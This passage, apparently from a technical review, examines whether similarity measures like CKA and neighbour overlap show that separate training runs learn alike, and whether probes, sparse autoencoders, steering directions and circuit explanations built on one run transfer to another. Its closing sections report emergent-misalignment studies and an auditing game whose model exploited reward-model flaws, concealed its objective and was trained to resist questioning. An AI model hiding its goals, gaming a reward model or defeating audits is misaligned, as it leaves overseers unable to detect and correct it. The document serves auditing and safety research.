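The overlap of 0.5 in the example is no higher than chance would produce. Each prompt has only four possible neighbours, so two random sets of two neighbours share one on average. In general, the overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1), regardless of the size of the models. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it is about 0.01.

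For CKA, the chance level is

√(d_A · d_B) / (m − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. With one neuron per run and five prompts, this gives 0.25, so the score of 0.74 is well above chance. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would have an average CKA of 0.05, and two with an effective dimension of 400 would have 0.39. Larger models can therefore look more alike simply because their activations vary in more directions.

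Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that reporting only the best match between layers also makes deeper models look more alike. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 chance scores is well above a typical one.

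Their remedy is to measure chance similarity directly by shuffling the inputs:

1. Keep run A's activations as they are, and randomly reassign run B's activations to different inputs. Run B's activations for a question about cooking might now be paired with run A's for a question about tax.
2. Calculate the similarity score again. The shuffle has destroyed any real correspondence, but each run still has the same activations, with the same number of dimensions.
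3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Turn the original score s into a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Calibration changes a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.20 and leaves a perfect score at 1. If the researcher reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must apply to every layer, and the threshold comes from the highest scores after shuffling. In simulations with unrelated random numbers, raw CKA rose with the width and depth of the models, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

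Shuffling tests whether two models respond to the same inputs in related ways. Two runs of the same training recipe almost certainly do, so an auditor learns little when they pass. The test also doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from training.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models differ in architecture, training data and objective. They named the idea after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a beach and its caption come from the same scene, so a model that becomes good at handling photographs and one that becomes good at handling text may learn the same regularities. In the idealised case they analysed mathematically, the models agree on all distances between inputs.

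To test this, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then calculated the neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers. The highest overlap tended to rise with the language model's performance, which means that better language models tended to group the captions more like the vision models grouped the images.

The trend was much clearer for neighbour overlap than for CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' remark that CKA showed only "a very weak trend of alignment", even between models that handle the same kind of input. The main evidence was therefore about each input's closest neighbours, although the mathematical argument covered all distances.

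The overlap can also be small. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned photographs, the median overlap was 0.043. This is over four times the chance level, but more than nine in ten neighbours still differed between the models. Pairs of vision models had a median of 0.189.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models converge on which attributes belong to which objects, for example that a lemon is yellow and sour. The features they extracted with sparse autoencoders often matched better across models than the original activations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Fehlauer and colleagues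 found that the predictions of runs with different seeds also agreed least on infrequent words.

### Does calibration remove the trend?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and caption test on 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

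Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have removed the trend. The threshold for the highest score over all layers closely follows the largest chance level of any pair of layers, which may not be the pair that gave the highest score. As models grow, this chance level can rise faster than the score. For example, suppose the highest CKA rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.56 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.32.

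The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA for four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models. A value of 1 means similarity always increased with size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose faster than the threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers (the middle or the last) and calibrated those scores, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

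Their explanation is incomplete, though. If calibrating the maximum were the only problem, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum should have avoided it. Shi and colleagues predicted that this would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

Even neighbour overlap, which both groups found robust to calibration, depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the rank correlation between model size and overlap was 0.84 with this step and −0.92 without it. For CKA, the correlation was 0.70 with the step and −1.00 without it. A claim that larger models converge therefore needs to hold under several reasonable ways of preparing the activations.

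### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on their distances, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and ignores how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. Its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, summarises its answer.

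You and colleagues used minimum spanning trees to compare the overall structure without comparing the distances themselves. Such a tree links all the inputs using the smallest possible total distance, and a tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, it tended to increase with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did. They therefore argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

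They then required the models to agree on distances too, by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling to make the models comparable, and τ here sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01, less than 6% remained in both cases. Stricter comparisons also flattened the trend with model capability. The models mainly agreed on which inputs belong together, and much less on how far apart they are.

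The tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the researchers could not establish that this agreement increased with model size.

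### Untrained models can look more alike

Shuffling removes the similarity expected between unrelated activations, but two models can also be similar because of their architecture. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured this with 14 language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights.

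These are raw scores, and the chance level may differ between trained and untrained models. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance can't account for this result because it would give less than 0.01 with k = 5 and 800 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers begin with similar representations because of their shared design, and that training makes them less similar. The prompts may also contribute to the initial similarity, since even an untrained network can respond similarly to prompts with the same wording or format.

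A CKA of 0.86 between two runs is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing. Two runs of one recipe have exactly the same architecture, so their untrained versions may be even more alike than those in this experiment. An auditor should compare the similarity of the trained models with that of two untrained copies, using the same inputs and layers.

CKA was also a poor predictor of whether two models would give the same answer. Pairs of models had an average CKA of 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones. Part of this gap could be due to group size, because the CKA expected by chance rises as the number of inputs falls. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that all the models solved, but with five inputs even unrelated models can score close to 1. Group size is less of a problem when comparing hard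 and easy problems, because those groups contained 201 and 224 problems. CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones. In mathematics, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

The choice of layer mattered much more. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models processed the problems in similar ways but prepared their answers differently. Some of this drop may come from comparing different model families, whose last layers must predict tokens from different vocabularies. Two runs of one recipe share a vocabulary, so the drop between them could be smaller. An auditor interested in refusals should still measure the later layers separately, because a high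 average across all layers could hide a difference there.

### Similarity between runs of one recipe

Almost all of this work compares models trained with different recipes, and much of it compares language models with vision models. The dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis is about whether such models become more alike as they get larger. An auditor who has examined one training run needs to know how similar a second run is when only the seed has changed. Low similarity between a vision model and a language model is weak evidence that two such runs would differ.

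Earlier work cited by Shi and colleagues found measurable differences between the representations of networks trained from different seeds. The PolyPythias probe results did not settle whether different runs arrange linguistic information in the same way. Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of nine of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs on captions of everyday photographs. They calculated neighbour overlap with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captions.

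Larger sets make the test stricter. In a set of 256 captions, the nearest neighbour of a caption about surfing might be any other caption about the sea, but a set of 16,384 may contain dozens about surfing, and the overlap is high only if both models place the same ones closest. Between vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. The fitted trends imply that a 64-fold increase in captions reduces the overlap by about 91% between vision and language models, 58% between two vision models and 4% between two Pythia runs. The Pythia runs also had the highest overlap of the three groups.

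This is good evidence that runs of one recipe share finer structure than models from different recipes, but weaker evidence that those runs behave alike. The trend was flat for all 36 pairs of runs, including those with the low-scoring outliers, seeds 3 and 4. The captions also describe ordinary scenes, so the result doesn't show whether the runs represent harmful requests in the same way.

Shi and colleagues also studied why runs might differ. A run might describe each input with two features, which its final layer combines into an output. Suppose three inputs have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). In another run, the first feature is ten times as large and the final layer gives it a tenth of the weight, so the outputs are identical and nothing in the task favours one run over the other. But the first input's nearest neighbour is now the third input instead of the second, because the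 second input's distance from it has grown from 1 to 10 while the third's is still 2.

They proved that in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, how much each run stretches its features can depend on its initial weights. More data does not remove this difference. In their experiments with small training steps, no pair of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, whether each run had 256 training examples or, in effect, infinitely many. With 4,096 or more examples, runs agreed reliably if training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and therefore penalises some ways of stretching the features more than others. Starting with very small weights also led runs to agree.

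Image classifiers only partly followed this theory. Shi and colleagues trained them on 250,000 images and compared the features used by their final layers. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both neighbours and distances. Without it, all 96 still agreed on neighbours, which the researchers had not expected, but only 65 agreed on distances. Training settings can therefore affect how similar two runs look, so an auditor should not assume that a similarity measured under one set of settings applies to another.

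Runs may also fall into separate groups, as they did in some of the behavioural experiments. Shi and colleagues describe a small reinforcement-learning task in which each run ends up with one of two arrangements of its features. If a run reaches the first with probability q, two runs match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

When 90% of runs reach the first arrangement and the rest reach the second, two randomly chosen runs match 82% of the time. An auditor who compares only one pair has a good chance of seeing a match and missing the other group.

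### What an auditor can infer from similarity

High similarity between two runs suggests that there may be a rule for translating A's activations into B's. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". The transform matters to an auditor because a probe reads a particular direction in A's activations, and the same information may lie in a different direction in B's. If CKA is close to 1, rotating and rescaling the activations should line up most of their variation. If only neighbour overlap is high, the rule might have to bend the space in complicated ways.

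A translation between two runs' activations may exist even when their similarity score is low. In the two-feature example, dividing the first feature by ten turns one run's activations into the other's exactly. The linear autoencoders that failed every test of distance and neighbours could also reliably keep the same information as each other, given enough data. An auditor who finds a low score could therefore still try to fit a translation, using both runs' activations on the same inputs.

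Shared structure can support a translation even between very different models, but the translation may be rough. Shi and colleagues describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who aligned vision and language models by rotation without using known image-caption pairs. On average, 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which is trained on matched images and captions.

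Two runs can also behave differently even when one's activations can be translated into the other's. The two networks described earlier that learned y = 2x have identical activations for every input, and therefore a CKA of 1, but they use those activations differently, so at x = 3 one returns 0 and the other returns 6. Comparing the last layers of language models reduces this risk because little computation follows them, but auditors still need to test the outputs.

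A high score can also hide a difference in the activations themselves. Two runs might have activations that vary equally in 100 independent directions and match in 99 of them, while the last direction in one run is unrelated to the last in the other. Their CKA would be 0.99. If run A uses its last direction to recognise requests for help with a weapon, run B may not recognise them at all. If that direction accounts for less variation than the others, which is likely for a rare kind of request, the score will be even closer to 1.

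The choice of inputs creates the same problem. Yao and colleagues note that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on another. An auditor could measure similarity separately on harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary questions, and examine run B more closely wherever the score is low. The auditor would still have to read B's answers to find out whether it refuses.

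## Testing whether audit tools built on one run work on another

Auditors often examine a model's internals with tools they build for that model. These include probes, circuit explanations, sparse autoencoder dictionaries (which list a direction for each feature) and steering directions (which change the model's behaviour when added to its activations). Similarity scores can't show whether these tools will work on a second run, so auditors have to test them directly.

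### A procedure and its controls

To test whether a tool carries over from run A to run B, an auditor can take four steps:

1. Build the tool on A and measure how well it works there on new inputs.
2. Apply it to B unchanged.
3. Give both models the same ordinary text, fit a map between their activations, use the map to translate the tool, and apply it to B again.
4. Build the same kind of tool on B from scratch, to see how well such a tool can work there.

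The share of the tool's performance that carries over is

(s_transferred − s_chance) / (s_new − s_chance)

where s_new is the score of the tool built on B. Suppose random guessing scores 50%, and a new probe scores 92% on B. If A's probe scores 52% unchanged and 86% after translation, 5% of the performance carries over directly and 86% after translation.

Although an auditor who has built a good probe on B doesn't need the one from A, comparing the two shows whether tools built on one run of a recipe are reliable on other runs. This matters when the examples needed to build new tools are scarce.

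The test needs several controls. The auditor should rebuild the tool on A with a new seed, because many tools vary even when the model stays the same. If two dictionaries built on A share 40% of their features, and one built on A and one built on B share 38%, changing the run made little difference. The text used to fit the map should contain no labelled examples of the property under test, because a flexible map could otherwise learn the property from them. To estimate chance performance, the auditor can fit the map to mismatched inputs or replace the translated direction with a random one of the same length.

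### Translating probes and steering directions

Probes and steering directions need different translations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one linear map that predicts B's activations from A's, with matrix M_AB, and another for the reverse, with matrix M_BA and offset b. A steering direction δ is a change in A's activations, so the matching change in B is

δ_B = M_AB · δ

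A probe with weights w gives the activations h_A a score of w·h_A. Replacing h_A with its prediction from B gives

w · (M_BA h_B + b) = (M_BAᵀ w) · h_B + w·b

The probe's weights for B are therefore M_BAᵀ w. The constant w·b affects only the threshold for a positive result.

Suppose each run has two activations, and the first is ten times as large in run B as in run A. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). Translating the probe like a steering direction would give the first activation a weight of 10 instead of 0.1, which is 100 times too large. The rules for translating probes and steering directions agree when B's activations are a rotation of A's.

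Probes have transferred well between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M were about as accurate as new ones, on average over eight classification datasets. Steering was less reliable. Directions that changed the language of the response in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model worked well in the 9-billion-parameter version for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. An auditor therefore has to test each steering direction rather than rely on an average success rate.

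Steering directions can also fail when an auditor moves them between runs of the same recipe without translating them. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) built three steering directions from one run of Pythia-70M by subtracting the average activations for contrasting sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones. When added unchanged to other runs, the directions altered the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. This measure counts any change in the output, so it doesn't show whether the text became more positive. Even a direction with no particular meaning in a model can disrupt it, so testing random directions would show how much of the effect was disruption.

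### Neurons that recur across runs

An auditor might also want to reuse labels for individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in each other model whose activations had the highest correlation with its own over 100 million tokens.

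With tens of thousands of candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models, which keeps the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was at least 0.5 higher without the mixing. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

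Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. They also tended to have good matches in all the other models, so an auditor who has found a neuron in two runs has some reason to expect it in a third. In a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and that disabling these neurons significantly raised the loss.

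For the remaining neurons, a label from one run is unlikely to apply to any single neuron in another. The other run may still represent the same information across many neurons, which is one reason auditors use sparse autoencoders.

### Feature dictionaries vary even on one model

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network with its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations of the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which determines the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. They matched features one to one across the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine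 similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them on Pythia-160M, and autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30% on Llama 3 8B.

These figures measure variation in the tool, because both autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same language model. An auditor who trained one autoencoder on run A and another on run B, and found that they shared 30% of their features, could not conclude that the runs differed.

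Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder can miss features that an auditor would want to see. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Failing to find a "deception" feature with one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

Two autoencoders can describe the same information with different features. Suppose one uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other uses (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so they share no features by the 0.7 standard.

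*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on one GPT-2 model. The average feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, by a looser standard based only on decoder directions. Some features almost never recurred, but as a group they occupied a similar part of the activation space in each autoencoder. An auditor could therefore get a more reproducible result by examining the whole group than by relying on one of its features.

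Removing features that rarely recurred hardly affected the reconstruction or the language model's loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features. The rarely recurring features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to surface patterns such as parts of words. This is only partly reassuring, because dangerous behaviour can be too rare to noticeably change the average loss.

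Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training on less data often gave almost the same reconstruction quality as training on 500 million tokens. But only 2% of features after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, closely matched those learned from 500 million.

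An auditor may be able to predict which features recur across autoencoders without training many of them. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this with a classifier that used six statistics from a single autoencoder. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Using only how often a feature was active gave 61%, and using only its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary gave 82%. Features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

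Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding predicted matches simply because a dense region offers more directions to match. They randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserved its density but destroyed any real correspondence, and crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance. The classifier predicts whether a feature will recur in another autoencoder trained on the same model, not whether it will recur in another run of the model.

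*PhysSAE* (2026) separates these two questions by varying both seeds. It studies small networks that solve physics equations, with three autoencoders for each network. The autoencoders' features matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. But a measure of the concentration of causally important features stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds. An audit finding based on this kind of summary measure can hold for another run even when the individual features don't match.

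### Applying one dictionary to several runs

Researchers can avoid variation between autoencoders by training one on run A and applying it to run B. McCann did this with nine independently trained runs of Pythia-70M, measuring how much of the variance in a run's activations the autoencoder could reconstruct. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation, and a negative score is worse than that.

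Applied unchanged, the autoencoder had average scores between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. McCann then fitted a rotation, R, to one batch of text by minimising

‖H_B R − H_A‖

where each row of H_A and H_B holds the two runs' activations for the same token, after subtracting their averages. With B's activations rotated in this way, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Reconstruction, however, is a weak test of whether the features keep their meaning. In a similar experiment on a much smaller transformer, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two runs' main directions of variation line up.

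McCann also checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both runs, which is a more useful test for an auditor. The average correlation between a feature's activations in the two Pythia runs rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. Many labels an auditor gave to features on A would therefore be unreliable on B, even after rotation.

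One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run, the decoder directions matched closely, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at the intermediate layers, yet the fitted rotations looked completely random. If run B's activations are a random rotation of run A's, a feature should point in an unrelated direction in run B. Its best match among 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity below 0.2.

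A possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same weights and changed little in training, which used only 65,536 tokens of text. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another type of autoencoder to shared starting weights. An auditor who compares separately trained dictionaries should therefore give each one its own seed.

Dictionaries can also stop working later in the same run. An autoencoder trained at step 3,000 of a Pythia-70M run scored 0.91 at that step and −0.86 at the end of the run. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73.

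### Different solutions to the same arithmetic task

Translation can fail completely when two runs compute the same answers from different information. Researchers can study this in small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number p. These networks often place the numbers around a circle, using cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) to represent the number a. The frequency k determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score of

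cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

Suppose the modulus p is 7, run A uses frequency 1 and run B uses frequency 3. The two runs agree on every sum. For 3 + 5, for example, both give their highest score to 1. But across the seven numbers, A's cosine and sine are uncorrelated with B's. Their CKA is therefore 0, no rotation or other linear map can turn B's representation into A's, and a probe that reads A's frequency would detect no signal in B.

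Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found such differences between seeds. They trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as rearrangements of five objects. Modular addition is a special case of this task, and in the general case objects called irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. The networks consistently used the same family of algorithms, but which representations they used and the order in which they learned them varied with the seed. An auditor who had worked out one network would know what to look for in the next, but would still have to find which representations it used.

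Networks can also differ in how they use the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms for modular addition. The "Clock" adds the two inputs' angles and produces the scores above. The "Pizza" averages the two points on the circle, which multiplies the scores by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

This factor is small when the inputs lie almost opposite each other. With p = 59 and k = 1, it is 1 for two equal inputs and only 0.03 for inputs that differ by 29. Networks can compensate by combining several frequencies. A Pizza network is most likely to fail on these nearly opposite pairs, but an auditor who had seen only a Clock network would have no reason to test them.

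Zhong and colleagues report that changing the initial weights can change the algorithm a model learns. But their main comparison is between two architectures, one with ordinary attention, which favours the Clock algorithm, and one with constant attention, which favours the Pizza algorithm. That comparison doesn't show how often runs of the same training recipe would learn different algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, which combines several approximate remainders to identify the answer. Both views can be right. The abstract description would carry over from a Clock network to a Pizza network, but a prediction about which inputs cause errors might not.

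### Attention heads and circuits

Circuit explanations of language models often name particular attention heads. Equivalent heads, like equivalent neurons, can be in different positions in different runs, so researchers have to match heads by function.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 runs of each of 26 small language-model configurations. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another run that divided its attention between tokens most similarly. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models, and longer prompts reduced stability further.

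The high scores in the first and last layers may partly reflect similarity among the heads within each layer, since a head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match in another run. Middle-layer heads were more distinctive, so an explanation that depends on one of them is harder to transfer. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA, which can be high even for untrained transformers, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

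Matching heads by one behaviour can also mislead. *Start Making Sense(s)* describes a head in Pythia-14M that, on average, directed 76% of its attention from an ambiguous word to the word that clarified it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". When the researchers separated the two words or changed the clue's part of speech, the heads they had identified in this model were only partly robust. An auditor who finds a similar head in one of the nine other Pythia-14M runs should repeat these tests before assuming it has the same function.

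*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares how all 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter model respond to many kinds of text. It uses *susceptibilities*, which measure how changes to one component's weights affect the loss on a particular token relative to the overall loss, and maps tokens with similar patterns of susceptibility close together. Across four seeds, similar kinds of token appeared in similar parts of the map. The main difference was in the "spacing fin", a group of spaces and line breaks that developed differently in seeds 3 and 4, so the overall organisation carried over better than this structure did.

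McCann tested a circuit explanation more directly, using a two-layer transformer that checks nested brackets. The explanation predicted how much the loss would rise after disabling each of ten components. McCann aligned four other runs with the original and measured the actual effects in them. The predictions correlated with the measurements at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the runs produced almost identical outputs. The runs also shared fixed input and output weights, which should have made the explanation easier to transfer.

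Rebuilding a circuit explanation on the same model can change it too. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for circuits behind toxic text and sycophancy, using two random selections of examples. On average, 77% of the connections found for toxic text appeared with both selections, as did 58% of those found for sycophancy. If circuits from two training runs overlap by 60%, the search method alone could therefore explain the differences. Steering directions built from the *CircuitSteer* circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for sycophancy, because averaging over many features reduced the effect of any one connection.

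### Shared directions and heads in emergent misalignment

Tools transfer more easily between fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. Fine-tuning usually leaves neurons and heads in the same places, so an auditor can often apply a tool without translating it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and applied it to versions of the model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning and tested whether steering with them changed the model's behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

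Examining one misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features among the roughly 2.1 million in the dictionary. Among the models the researchers studied, the increase in such features' activation on a single prompt could separate aligned models from misaligned ones. A feature found on one model therefore became a quick test for the others, which would save an auditor work. The researchers ranked the features by averaging over nine models trained from the same pretrained model on different datasets, so the result mainly concerns changes in data.

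In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models, as Haseeb and Tahir (2026) recount in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* This suggests that the models represent misalignment similarly, but they might still use different components to produce it.

Haseeb and Tahir tested this on three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. In each version, they estimated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model to measure how far each one moved the activations in that direction.

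Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads tested, the three versions would share about 0.001 heads on average. However, some heads may respond strongly to any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model in the same way would help rule this out.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affected behaviour by replacing the outputs of each version's top five with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with 144 answers per condition. The result for random heads is an average over ten sets from the same layers.

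| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads reduced misalignment in all three versions without making the answers less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one version to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers, so the heads were partly interchangeable between versions.

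The answers came from only nine prompts, and the remaining misalignment shows that the five heads were not the whole mechanism. The experiment shows that different harmful datasets can affect the same heads, but all three versions used the same training seed. As Haseeb and Tahir note, it doesn't establish whether those heads would recur with independent seeds. Researchers could test that by fine-tuning on one dataset with several seeds and repeating the head replacements.

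### Replicating an auditing game

An auditing game tests whether people can discover a flaw that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams. Their model exploited flaws in a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. For example, it recommended films in answers that had nothing to do with films, because the reward model supposedly favoured this. It also learned to conceal its objective.

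*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same hidden objective as the original Claude model. It also replaced a combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and changed the format of the synthetic training documents. Any of these changes could affect an audit, so differences from the original do not measure variation between seeds.

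Two methods from the original game also worked in the replication until Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questioning, after which both methods' success rates fell to nearly zero. The first was to ask the model to write the user's side of a conversation, which had revealed information about the reward model's flaws in 1.2% of samples in the original game. The second was to ask it to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, which had succeeded in 11.4%.

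The first method's failure is only weak evidence that the models differ. The researchers took only 100 samples, and a method that succeeds 1.2% of the time would fail on all 100 about 30% of the time. A method that succeeds 11.4% of the time would fail on all 100 only about five times in a million. The second method had therefore become much less effective, and an auditor who relied on it could have wrongly cleared the new model.

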